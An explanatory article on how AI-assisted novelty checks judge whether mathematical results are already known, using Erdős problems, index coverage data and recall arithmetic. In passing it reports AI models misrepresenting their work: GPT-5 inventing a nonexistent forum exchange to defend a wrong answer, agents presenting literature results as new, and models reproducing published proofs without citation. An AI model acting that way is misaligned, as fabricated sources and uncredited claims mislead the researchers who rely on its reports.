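# How language-model novelty checks miss known mathematical results and mistake new ones for old

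## What a novelty check does and the two errors it can make

A novelty check is a procedure for deciding whether a mathematical statement, called the candidate statement, is already known. Mathematicians have always done this informally before writing up a theorem, by asking colleagues, following references and guessing what terms someone else might have used for the same idea. Since 2025, language models have done a growing share of this work. Other language models have created much of the need for it by producing statements and proofs faster than experts can look them up. An automated check usually combines a search through existing theorems with a model that compares the search results with the candidate statement. A prior result is any earlier result that contains the candidate statement or directly implies it.

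### A correct proof can still be an old one

A proof shows that a statement follows from accepted assumptions, and it is no less valid if someone else has already proved the same statement. Novelty depends on what other people have written, so checking the proof alone cannot establish whether the result is new.

Lean is software for verifying proofs. A person or a program writes the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean tests every step. A theorem can pass this check and still be old, which is the starting point of Porto's *Beyond Correctness* (2026). Porto also warns against treating absence from Mathlib, Lean's main library, as novelty. Mathlib holds over 230,000 theorems, according to *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026), but formal libraries of this kind cover only a fraction of mathematics. Mathlib lacks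 most of what journals have published, as well as many trivial statements that Lean's automatic tactics prove in seconds.

A solution can be correct without being new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, produced a correct solution to Problem 397 from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that the problem had already appeared in the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

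Experts make the same mistake in their own fields. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe trying to find how few parity checks (even-or-odd tests on the edges of a graph with n vertices) are enough to make every clique (fully connected group of vertices) fail at least one test. GPT-5 proved that at least n/2, rounded down, are necessary. The two then found a construction that meets this bound, which fully answered a question they had wondered about for years. Noga Alon had posted the same answer almost three years earlier, and GPT-5's argument was identical to his. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro afresh whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. The bound had first been proved without a search for its source.

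### More statements than readers

People miss prior results too. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 preprints withdrawn from arXiv, of which 2.5%, or roughly 350, duplicated earlier work. That figure includes only duplicates that their authors noticed and withdrew. Still, a human author usually spends weeks or months on a theorem and comes across related work along the way, while a program can skip that stage.

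Rediscovery is routine in machine-generated mathematics. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, describe an early project in which researchers fitted a linear regression to a large collection of geometries from string theory and arrived at a known conjecture. A second model, trained on a related question, led them to a new conjecture, which mathematicians later proved. Programs have since generated conjectures in larger numbers. LeanConjecturer, which writes them in Lean, produced 12,289 from 40 seed files, and Porto reports that 3,776 were valid and nontrivial.

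In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems and used around three hours of computing per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, and adds that this does not settle whether they are new. The number in that title is lower because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release over a sign error. If a specialist needed just one working day per family to search the literature, checking this release would take that person about a year and a half.

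Lean can do part of the work of checking whether a proof is correct, but no comparable tool exists for checking whether a result is new. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 Erdős problems. Checking whether its solutions were already known, and whether they answered the intended question, took longer than any other step.

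### From statement to verdict

Porto's system, AViD, runs the whole procedure, so it serves well as a specimen.

The check begins by fixing the candidate statement, with all its hypotheses. AViD extracts the theorems and lemmas from an article and has a language model translate each one into Lean. This step can introduce mistakes. One of Porto's translations compiled even though it contained only one direction of an "if and only if" theorem. Any verdict on such a translation applies to a different statement from the one in the article.

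The novelty check then searches an index, which is a stored collection arranged so that a program can find items in it quickly. Theorem search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The search engine embeds every theorem in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the theorems whose embeddings are closest to the query's. "Every bounded monotone sequence of real numbers converges" and "an increasing sequence with an upper bound has a limit" share few words, but their embeddings should be close even though they are different theorems, since the second covers only increasing sequences.

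The engine keeps only a short list, often 20 items. AViD also removes the article being checked and anything published after it.

A model judge then compares the candidate statement with each surviving result. AViD's judge labels each comparison as equivalent, generalization, specialization, or different. AViD sends both generalizations and specializations to a human reviewer, although a more general prior result normally means the candidate is not new, while a narrower one means it may still be new.

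If the judge finds an equivalent result, AViD counts the candidate statement as known. If the search returns nothing, or the judge rejects everything it returned, AViD reports the statement as new. So "new" means that one particular search found no match, and the reliability of that verdict depends on the search.

### The Erdős Problems database

People also give such verdicts, and many of the documented cases come from a public list of them. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered questions through them and his letters until his death in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these questions on a website, at first for his own use. He had found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Each problem has a page with its statement, status and notes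 on the literature, and visitors have been able to comment since August 2025.

At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. A snapshot from 17 October 2026 in *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows 1,221 problems, 645 of them open or unresolved. The changes of status reflect both new proofs and old proofs that somebody found.

"Open" has a weaker meaning on Erdős Problems than outsiders tend to assume. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, take it to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Under each open problem, Bloom notes that the status reflects his current belief, and he asks readers to search the literature themselves before investing serious effort. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI accepts an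 open problem for its FrontierMath benchmark only if serious attempts to solve it have failed, as its *About FrontierMath* explains. An Erdős problem may be listed as open even though nobody has tried to solve it.

The database is a good place to catch errors because the statements are short, the dates are public and many people are watching. But it can't reliably show how often errors happen in mathematics generally, because most of its problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. Each problem also has a famous name attached, which gives a searcher a starting point that a new conjecture generated by a program lacks.

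### Missed prior results and false matches

A novelty check can miss a prior result, labeling a known statement as new, or make a false match, labeling a new statement as known.

When a novelty check misses an earlier result, a known result is credited as new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published, and Weil deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. On Christmas morning that year, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a GPT-5.2 proof for Problem 333, believing it to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved alone. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question, and Barreto wrote that he had now been fooled this way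 twice.

Work on an old result also takes time that experts could spend elsewhere. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent a while on Problem 490 before he found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. A reviewer who reads one may check the whole argument before discovering that the theorem is decades old.

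A result can get too much credit for originality even when its theorem is new. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. A check that compares only theorem statements could pass both, because the borrowed ideas were in the proofs.

When a novelty check mistakes a new result for a known one, a discovery is lost, and usually nobody notices. If a program filters thousands of conjectures and deletes those that look familiar, no one reads the rejects, so no one catches the mistake. Most documented errors are therefore missed prior results, but this is weak evidence about which error is more common.

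The limited evidence on false matches concerns how they arise. For three of the seven articles that Porto examined closely, the search returned the article itself, and the judge accepted it as a match. A new paper would be mistaken for a known result in the same way if the index already contained it. In another case, AViD declared a 2012 article known because of a 2018 paper. Porto counts this as a false positive and added the date filter to prevent it, which changed the verdict to "new". But the article came from a set that had been withdrawn by their authors as duplicates of earlier results. The original verdict was therefore correct, even though a 2018 paper could not be prior work for a 2012 article, and the change to "new" made AViD miss a known result.

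A language model can also make up a match. While GPT-5 was still defending a wrong answer to the clique question, it cited a nonexistent online forum exchange in which one of the two researchers had asked the question and received the same answer.

Recall and precision measure the two errors separately. Recall is the share of known statements that the check recognises as known, so missed prior results lower it. Precision is the share of "known" verdicts that are correct, so false matches lower it. Either number alone is easy to inflate. For example, a program that labels every statement as known has perfect recall but misclassifies every new result.

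### Where recall goes

A known statement has to survive three stages before the check recognises it, and the survival rates multiply:

**recall = coverage × retrieval × recognition**

- Coverage is the share of known statements for which the index contains a prior result at all.
- Retrieval is the share of those covered statements for which the search puts a prior result on the short list.
- Recognition is the share of those retrieved cases in which the judge accepts the match.

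Each factor counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. A hypothetical check with a coverage of 0.6, a retrieval rate of 0.45 and a recognition rate of 0.9 has a recall of 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.243. It misses about three in four known statements, even though its judge recognizes 90% of the known statements that reach it.

Alexander and colleagues measured a real counterpart to the middle number when they tested their theorem search engine on 111 queries. The right theorem was among the first 20 results for 45.0% of the queries, a measure called Hit@20. They had confirmed beforehand that every target was in the index, so the figure measures retrieval alone. The engine may do worse in a novelty check, because three mathematicians wrote the test queries about theorems they knew well. Multiplying rates from different tests is risky for the same reason, since the formula is exact only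 when all three factors describe the same set of statements.

Suppose the invented check is given 1,000 candidate statements, of which 800 are known and 200 are new, and wrongly flags 5% of the new ones as known. It flags about 194 of the known statements and 10 of the new ones, so its precision is 95%. But only 190 of the 796 or so statements it calls new are actually new, so the check raises the share of new statements only from 20% to 24%.

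A flawless judge would raise the recall of this check only from 0.243 to 0.27, while complete coverage would raise it to 0.405 and perfect retrieval to 0.54. The best stage to improve therefore depends on where the losses occur. Coverage depends on whoever builds the index, and is worst for old, foreign-language and badly catalogued sources. Retrieval depends on how well the search handles a theorem stated in unfamiliar vocabulary or at another level of generality. Recognition depends on how well two statements are compared, whether by a model judge or with help from a proof assistant. If the checker is a chatbot with web access, nobody can list what its index contains, so its coverage can only be guessed.

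All three factors also depend on which statements count as known. Somebody has to decide whether to include olympiad exercises and special cases that no one has written down.

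## Deciding what counts as already known

Every new theorem would count as known under the simplest definition, which treats a statement as known if it is logically equivalent to a theorem that someone has already proved. This is because all theorems within a theory are equivalent. If the axioms prove A and prove B, they also prove "A if and only if B". For example, standard mathematics proves that 2 + 2 = 4 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true (the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2). Fermat's Last Theorem would therefore have counted as known as soon as someone proved that 2 + 2 = 4.

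The definition fails because it ignores how much work a derivation takes. A more useful rule is to count a candidate statement as known if a specialist could derive it from a stated result in a short, routine step. The step has to be short because the axioms are stated results too, and they imply every theorem.

What counts as routine changes over time. In the 1980s Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from a conjecture about elliptic curves. When Andrew Wiles proved enough of that conjecture in the 1990s, Fermat's Last Theorem followed at once. Without Ribet's theorem, deducing one from the other would still have been a research problem.

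The derivation must also use the earlier result. Otherwise 2 + 2 = 4 would count as following from any theorem, since it can be proved quickly without one. AViD has a separate verdict for such trivial statements. Before searching, the system gives each of Lean's automatic tactics 10 or 30 seconds to prove the statement alone. This time limit makes "routine" precise, but Porto found that the outcome depends on how the statement is written in Lean. One tactic proved within its limit that the sum of four even numbers is even, but overran the limit more than tenfold on a more complicated version of the same statement.

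### From the same statement to a shared method

The result that every tree with n vertices has n − 1 edges is enough to illustrate the range. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some joined by lines, called edges. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops.

| Relation to the prior result | Candidate statement | Step needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same statement | A finite tree has one more vertex than it has edges. | Reword it. |
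| Renamed statement | Every finite contractible graph has Euler characteristic 1. | Unpack the terms. A finite graph is contractible (it can shrink continuously to a point) exactly when it is a tree, and its Euler characteristic is vertices minus edges: n − (n − 1) = 1. |
| Special case | Every tree with 100 vertices has 99 edges. | Set n = 100. |
| Immediate corollary | A graph with n vertices, no closed loops and k separate pieces has n − k edges. | Each piece is a tree, so it has one edge fewer than it has vertices. Add up the k pieces. |
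| Combination of two known results | In a tree with n vertices, the average number of edges at a vertex is 2 − 2/n. | A second theorem says that counting the edges at every vertex counts each edge twice. The total is 2(n − 1), and dividing by n gives the average. |
| New statement with a known method | With q colours, there are q(q − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ ways to colour a tree with n vertices so that neighbours differ. | The edge count doesn't give this, but its usual proof carries over. Remove a vertex that has only one neighbour, colour the smaller tree, then put the vertex back with q − 1 choices of colour. |

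All of these are textbook facts, so the last one is "new" only in relation to the theorem about edges.

Results further down the table take more work to prove, but they don't become more general. The corollary about separate pieces is broader than the tree theorem, which is its k = 1 case, yet its proof takes one line. So a checker can't assume that a candidate is new just because it covers more than the prior result.

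The definition of "already known" also needs a limit on how many earlier results can be combined. Every proof combines earlier results, so without a limit no theorem would count as new. A result that follows from two theorems and a line of arithmetic is already known, but one that takes thirty pages to derive from twenty theorems is usually new.

Erdős Problem 652 is an intermediate case. It concerns n points in the plane, ranked from fewest to most by how many distinct distances each has to the others. The question is roughly whether the kth-lowest count, measured in multiples of √n, must grow without bound as k increases. Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that Feng and colleagues ran on the Erdős problems, drew circles around each of the k lowest-ranked points, one for each distance from that point to another. Each remaining point lies on at least k of these circles. A 1998 theorem by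 János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how often points and curves can meet, which implies that the kth-lowest count is at least a constant times k^(1/4)√n. The whole argument takes about a page and relies mostly on the published theorem. Aletheia had cited the theorem with incorrect exponents and a theorem number that the team could not trace, so they replaced it with the correct version.

### New statements, new proofs and new ideas

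An old theorem can have a new proof. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying any finite list of them and adding one. Euler proved this again about two thousand years later by showing that the reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity. A novelty check that compares only statements would correctly classify Euler's theorem as known, but it would miss his proof, which introduced a way of studying primes through infinite sums that number theorists still use.

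The tree colouring is the reverse case, a different statement with an old proof. Many of the first AI solutions to Erdős problems were similar. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a trade-off between how much of the work AI did and how difficult or novel the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. For many of them, people then found a very similar result in the literature, proved by a similar method.

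*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) separates the question of whether the problem had already been solved from the question of how novel the proof is. Before discussing the proof's novelty, it reports that nobody had found earlier literature resolving the problem, including a contributor who had found such literature for other AI solutions. The problem was stated vaguely on the website and it was unclear what Erdős had meant, so "not previously solved" applies to the interpretation that people eventually settled on.

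New ideas are harder to identify than new statements or new proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. It can take experts some time to tell a significant idea from repackaged work. Porto's system compares proofs by the lemmas they use in Lean, but he concedes that it can't recognise when a definition that recasts a problem, or a method that works in other fields, is new.

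### Three ways of sorting results

Feng and colleagues sort their results into four categories:

- Autonomous resolution: Aletheia found the first correct solution.
- Partial solution: the problem contained several questions, and Aletheia was the first to answer one of them.
- Independent rediscovery: Aletheia worked out a correct solution, and people later found another one in the literature.
- Literature identification: Aletheia found that the literature already contained an explicit solution.

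The answer was already known in both rediscovery and identification. The two categories differ in how Aletheia reached it, which matters for judging its ability but not for deciding whether the theorem is new.

Whether a solution counts as partial depends on which version of the question is used. The question in Problem 654 is whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n distinct distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample by placing all the points on two perpendicular lines. This fully answered the question on the Erdős Problems website, but Erdős had elsewhere asked a version in which no three points may lie on a line, and the counterexample breaks that condition. The team therefore counted it as a partial solution.

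AViD's judge compares two statements and ignores where either came from. Its labels ("equivalent", "generalization", "specialization" and "different") describe which statement is broader. None describes a corollary that is neither broader nor narrower, or a statement that follows from two earlier theorems together. If the search retrieved the Pach–Sharir theorem for Problem 652, the natural label would be "different", and AViD would report the statement as new. The natural label for the corollary about separate pieces of a graph is "generalization", so a person would have to review a one-line deduction.

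Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, have a category for such deductions. They scanned papers on Banach spaces (vector spaces, often infinite-dimensional, with a notion of length and no missing limit points) for phrases such as "we do not know", and had AI agents try to answer the questions they found. Early on, an agent would sometimes find a theorem in the literature and write as if it had proved something new. They then introduced two categories for answers that come from the literature. An answer is explicit if another paper answers the original question outright, and implied if an existing theorem answers it only after the agent has identified or reformulated something. They count neither as a new result.

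| Type of literature answer | Records | Unique source papers |
|---|---|---|
| Already answered | 140 | 137 |
| Implied answer | 116 | 114 |

These figures come from a run on 1,433 papers. The first column counts the records the agents filed, and the second counts the distinct papers from which they took the questions, not the papers that contained the answers. One source paper can contribute several records. Adding the two paper counts could double-count papers, since the same paper could appear in both rows.

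Of the 256 records, 116 (about 45%) were implied answers. This is unusually direct evidence that a search for explicit answers alone would miss many known answers, though it comes from one field and the agents assigned the labels. Acuaviva and Acuaviva report that people verified 31 packets (the agents' write-ups of results) and rejected 10, but they list these by outcome and not by category, so the accuracy of the literature labels is uncertain. The searches also weren't exhaustive, so some of the 228 records that the agents filed as full solutions or counterexamples may be known answers too.

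The split between explicit and implied answers is the most useful of these distinctions for a novelty check. AViD's labels are easier to apply automatically, but they leave out many of the cases between "the same theorem" and "a different theorem". The DeepMind categories depend on how the solver reached its answer, which a checker cannot determine from a statement alone.

### Folklore, remarks and unnoticed answers

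Mathematicians use "folklore" for results that specialists know but that may have no proper published source. Problem 935 is an example of how awkward these results are to classify. It concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime factor that occurs only once. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 2³ × 3² = 72. One part of the problem is to determine whether the powerful part of a product of three or more consecutive numbers, starting at n, can become arbitrarily large compared with n².

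Aletheia started from pairs of consecutive numbers, such as 8 and 9, in which every prime factor is repeated. The equation x² − 8y² = 1 gives infinitely many such pairs, and Aletheia chose ones where the number after the pair is divisible by the square of a large prime. Feng and colleagues described the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, but they at first counted it as one of Aletheia's autonomous solutions.

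Then Wouter van Doorn noticed that the question was almost identical to one in Problem 367, and that Aletheia's construction matched one he had posted in a comment on that problem's page in November 2025. The team reclassified the result as an independent rediscovery, which reduced its count of autonomous solutions to five. The experts' familiarity with the argument had not led the team to do so. Counting a result as known only if someone has written it down is reasonable for an automated check, which can't find anything else, but some "new" results will then be familiar to every specialist who reads them.

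Informal sources can also be incomplete. Problem 659 asks for a set of n points with few distinct distances overall, in which every four points determine at least three distances. Feng and colleagues found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which presents an argument by him and Ben Lund. The post left out one of the six arrangements of four points that have to be excluded, a trapezoid whose base is as long as its diagonal. Aletheia's proof excludes it in one sentence. The team classified this as a rediscovery too, treating a nearly complete argument as prior work. That seems right when the missing step is so short, although the gap could have been the difficult part.

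People sometimes answer a question without knowing that anyone has asked it. Problem 1089 asks for the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n distinct distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that it was a question of Erdős. Researchers in their field study the largest sets of points with at most s distinct distances. If the largest set with at most n − 1 distances has M points, then M + 1 points guarantee n distances. The answers to the two questions therefore differ only by one, although the Erdős question is phrased as a minimum and the Bannais' as a maximum.

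The remark should count as prior work even if its author didn't know about the original problem, because the proof is valid either way. A check that requires the source to mention the problem would miss the remark.

### Is an implied result already known?

Mathematicians have good reason to count a consequence of a known theorem as known, even if nobody has published it. They state a theorem and leave out most of its consequences because any competent reader can work them out. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a slow process called canonicalization, in which a field restates a result in its natural generality and absorbs it into its textbooks. After that, there is little reason to publish the special cases, so their absence from the literature is poor evidence that they are new. If every unpublished consequence counted as a discovery, a program could take a theorem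 about all trees and announce a new result for trees with 101 vertices, then 102, and so on.

The objection to counting routine consequences as known is that somebody still has to notice them. The answer to Problem 333, which briefly passed for an AI breakthrough at Christmas 2025, follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977. Erdős missed the connection and posed the problem in print in 1980. A step can look routine only because someone has already pointed out where to start. Also, if "routine" in an automated check means whatever the best available model can derive quickly, a better model has the odd effect of making more statements count as known without anyone publishing anything.

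A result implied by earlier work should still count as known when the question is who deserves credit for it, because the earlier author did nearly all the work of proving it.

But noticing the connection also has value, and a checker can preserve it by reporting both the prior result and the step from it to the candidate. A reader can then judge whether the step is short.

Writing out the step also guards against false matches. For the second part of Problem 1040, Aletheia's output cited a published result as implying the answer, but that result covered only cases satisfying extra assumptions. A checker that accepted the claim without comparing the hypotheses would have classified an open question as already known.

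The definition of "known" can change a checker's measured recall considerably. Suppose a checker recognised all 140 explicit answers in the Banach space project and none of the 116 implied ones. Its recall would be 100% if only explicit answers count as known, but 140/256, or about 55%, if implied answers count too. Two recall figures are comparable only if their tests use the same definition.

### Degrees of contamination

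Whether a result is known is a separate question from whether its solver used earlier work. Tao lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements of AI results often omit, along with the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. He mentions it in passing and does not define degrees of contamination.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of ways a model can draw on known work. At one end, it reproduces a solution that is already in the literature and in its training data. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution belongs.

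Two of the rediscoveries show the difference. For Problem 935, van Doorn's comment appeared after the cutoff date of the model's training data, and according to the logs, Aletheia did not open the page, so it did not get the known result from that comment. For Problem 1089, the logs contain no record of Aletheia opening the Bannais' 1981 paper, but they contain many mentions of the paper's sequel. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism, in which a model reproduces something from its training without citing it. They also acknowledge that reading the logs cannot uncover everything a model absorbed in training.

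Testing AI systems on problems whose solutions have never been posted online can remove the most severe contamination. The First Proof project does this with research problems whose solutions its contributors know. Even so, Porto reports that in the project's second round, systems did better on problems that resembled published results. In several cases the systems translated an existing proof line by line, down to its notation, without citing it.

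## Searching for results in old, foreign-language and poorly indexed sources

A result can be known by any sensible definition and still be missing from every index that a novelty check searches. Better retrieval or a better judge can't help, because the result never reaches them. Porto found that most of the earlier works that led him to withdraw papers date from before 1991. He argues that this is no accident, because a theorem that people re-prove without noticing tends to be old and established, which is the kind that theorem indexes cover worst.

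### How a source drops out of reach

Before an old theorem can appear in an index, somebody has to scan the page, and software has to turn the scan into text. The people building the index have to obtain that text and decide to include it. Then a parser, a program that splits a document into its parts, has to recognise the theorem.

Some sources have never been scanned, most likely theses, conference volumes and books from small publishers. Others exist only as scans that optical character recognition (OCR) software, which identifies characters by their shape, reads badly. A misread character rarely matters in ordinary prose, but in a formula it can change the theorem. For example, reading 2ⁿ as 2n turns exponential growth into linear growth.

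Paywalls block access to papers that exist in digital form. A chatbot with web access can often read such a paper's title and abstract but not the lemmas inside. Index builders run into the same problem. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) listed 3,300 textbooks from five publishers for the theorem search engine described in *Matlas*, but collected only 1,900. Copyright also limits what builders can share. Alexander and colleagues let anyone search their whole collection, but the downloadable copy leaves out theorems from arXiv papers without a permissive licence, so a novelty check built on it would cover less than one that queries the website.

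A parser can also fail on a file that is freely available. Most mathematicians write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which authors mark the start and end of each theorem with commands whose names they choose. AViD's parser has a fixed list of English and Spanish names, and it could not process 7 of the 33 withdrawn papers that Porto first selected. Some of the seven used an older dialect of LaTeX, and others used names such as "inizio" and "numero", the Italian for "beginning" and "number". AViD uses this parser on the article it is checking, but anyone extracting theorems for an index has to handle the same variety of names and dialects.

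Alexander and colleagues tried three methods in turn to extract theorems from the LaTeX source of papers. A LaTeX-reading library handled about 422,000 papers. For another 137,000, they compiled each paper with an added package that records its theorems. For the last 30,000, they ran a plain text search for the commands that open and close a theorem. The library sometimes cut a theorem short when a paper relied on a package it could not interpret, so they deleted statements that were under eight characters long or ended in "and" or "let". They acknowledge that some remaining statements may still be fragments.

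The most serious loss at this stage affects results that nobody labelled as theorems. Alexander and colleagues' collection of 9.2 million results consists entirely of lemmas, theorems, propositions and corollaries. It therefore omits any result that an author put in a remark, an example or a footnote, even if the index covers the rest of the paper.

### What the two largest indexes contain

AViD searches TheoremSearch, which Alexander and colleagues built, and Matlas. Both are large collections of informal mathematics, meaning mathematics written for people rather than for a proof assistant.

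| | TheoremSearch | Matlas |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 9.2 million | 8.07 million |
| Main source | arXiv papers (99.5% of statements) | 435,000 journal papers |
| Other sources | ProofWiki, the Stacks Project and five smaller ones (38,974 statements) | 1,900 textbooks |
| Period | Mostly since 1991, when arXiv opened | 1826 to 2025 |
| Input | LaTeX files | OCR text from PDFs |
| Selection | Papers in mathematics and neighbouring fields that the parsers can read | 180 journals, chosen by citations |

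The totals count some theorems twice, since many mathematicians post a paper on arXiv and later publish it in one of the 180 journals, so together they cover fewer than 17 million different theorems. Adding more arXiv papers won't fill the gap before 1991. Porto mentions a newer collection, TheoremGraph, with 11.7 million statements, but these also come from arXiv.

Matlas goes back much further, but its coverage is less complete than "1826 to 2025" suggests. Ju and colleagues chose journals by their citations in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, which invites leading researchers to speak. A journal qualified if the proceedings cited its papers from 2007 to 2021 more than 50 times and it had published at least 100 papers in those years.

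A journal that closed in 2006 can't qualify for Matlas, whatever it published before then, and a small national journal is unlikely to qualify because congress speakers seldom cite it. The old papers in Matlas therefore come from journals that were still prominent in the twenty-first century. Ju and colleagues obtained 606,000 papers from these journals, which they describe as a subset of what the journals have published, and found mathematical statements in 435,000 of them.

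They explain the other 171,000 by pointing to papers in areas such as computational physics that contain no such statements. That probably explains many of them, but the extraction relies on the formatting that sets a theorem apart from the surrounding text, so it may also have missed older papers that state their results in the middle of a paragraph.

The citation rule makes sense for one of Ju and colleagues' purposes, which is to give AI systems reliable statements to build on, because a false lemma from a careless journal could invalidate a long proof. For a novelty check, however, a correct theorem in an obscure journal also counts as known, and people are more likely to have overlooked it. Matlas filters out little-cited journals, so it leaves out many of the places where a forgotten result is most likely to be.

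### Twelve earlier works, none of them found

Porto tested the coverage of TheoremSearch and Matlas. Of the 26 withdrawn papers he studied, 12 had a withdrawal notice that identified the earlier work. He searched both tools for each of these 12 works by its exact name and found none of them.

Zero out of twelve does not mean that coverage is zero. Suppose the indexes contain a share c of all such works, and that the twelve are a random sample. The chance that all twelve are missing is then (1 − c)¹². With a coverage of 10%, this would happen in about 28% of tests, so the result is quite compatible with 10%. To find the highest coverage that it doesn't rule out at the usual 95% level, set the chance equal to 5%:

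**(1 − c)¹² = 0.05, so c = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22**

If coverage were above 22%, fewer than one in twenty tests like this would find nothing. This one-sided bound limits how high coverage could plausibly be, but not how low.

The bound rests on a weak sample, because the twelve works are not a random selection. They come from papers whose authors missed the earlier work when they wrote, so they lean towards results that are hard to find. They also include only cases where the authors later named the work they had missed. The twelve may be missing for a shared reason, such as their age, in which case they give less information than twelve independent cases would.

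The method is also open to doubt, because both engines compare a query with the content of theorems. A search for a work by name could therefore miss a paper that the index contains, although Porto calls such a search more permissive than a search by statement. Checking each engine's list of papers for the twelve works would be more reliable.

A search can find a theorem without finding its original source, because a later textbook or survey that repeats the theorem also counts towards coverage if it is in the index. For example, AViD's date filter ruled out a 2018 paper as prior work for a withdrawn 2012 article, but that paper could properly count against a program that generated the same statement today. Coverage for new candidates may therefore be well above what the twelve-work test suggests, at least for theorems that later authors have restated.

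AViD can miss an old theorem if nobody has restated it in a place the index covers. One of the withdrawn papers contained two results. The author had credited the first to an earlier paper, and withdrew the article because G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood had proved the second around 1928. AViD retrieved the earlier paper for the first result and nothing for the second.

Porto concludes that the maximum recall depends on coverage, not on the similarity measure or the judge. That seems right for these papers, but it is unclear how far it holds for other known statements, because a set of results that people failed to find will always make coverage look poor.

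### A footnote, a remark, an example and a contest problem

Missing answers to several Erdős problems turned up in parts of sources that few people would search, though the sources were not especially rare.

Problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, begins with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number, you choose a remainder and cross out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the number. Suppose that, whichever remainders you choose, the integers left at the end make up a vanishing share of all integers. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any positive share ε, however small, there must be a k such that using only the first k numbers leaves less than ε of the integers, whichever remainders you choose.

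In January 2026 Neel Somani obtained a proof of an Erdős problem from a language model. The proof used ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over the long run, and Terence Tao at first described it as perhaps the least ambiguous case so far of an AI solving one of these problems. KoishiChan, a user of the Erdős Problems site, then noticed a much shorter proof using two older results.

The first is C. A. Rogers's theorem that choosing remainder 0 every time leaves the most integers. With the list 2, 4, for example, crossing out the multiples of both removes only half of the integers, because every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2. Crossing out the multiples of 2 and the numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 removes three quarters. By Rogers's theorem, we need only consider remainder 0, where the crossed-out integers are multiples of the listed numbers. For multiples,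 Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936 that the share left by the first k numbers shrinks towards the share left by the whole list. In this problem the whole list leaves a share of zero, so the answer is yes.

Rogers never published his theorem. It appears on three pages of a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who say in a footnote that Rogers had communicated it to them. Tao found it cited in only three later papers and could find no copy online. The five well-known number theorists who wrote one of those papers, in 2007, learned of the theorem only because a colleague, Gérald Tenenbaum, pointed it out. Even Erdős, who had proved the other half of the answer, seems not to have known or remembered the theorem when he posed the question.

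This made the status of the AI solution confusing. In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues describe Problem 281 in the text as redundant with the literature, but a table still lists it among the problems that AI resolved autonomously.

The answer to Problem 1089, which asks how many points are needed to guarantee n distinct distances, is in the second part of a numbered remark in the Bannais' 1981 paper. An index of only lemmas, theorems, propositions and corollaries would omit the remark even if it included the paper. Aletheia reached the answer through the sequel, a 1983 paper by the Bannais and Dennis Stanton with very similar bibliographic details. It used a theorem from the sequel, which limits a set in d-dimensional space with at most s distinct distances to (d + s choose s) points, and then built a set almost that large.

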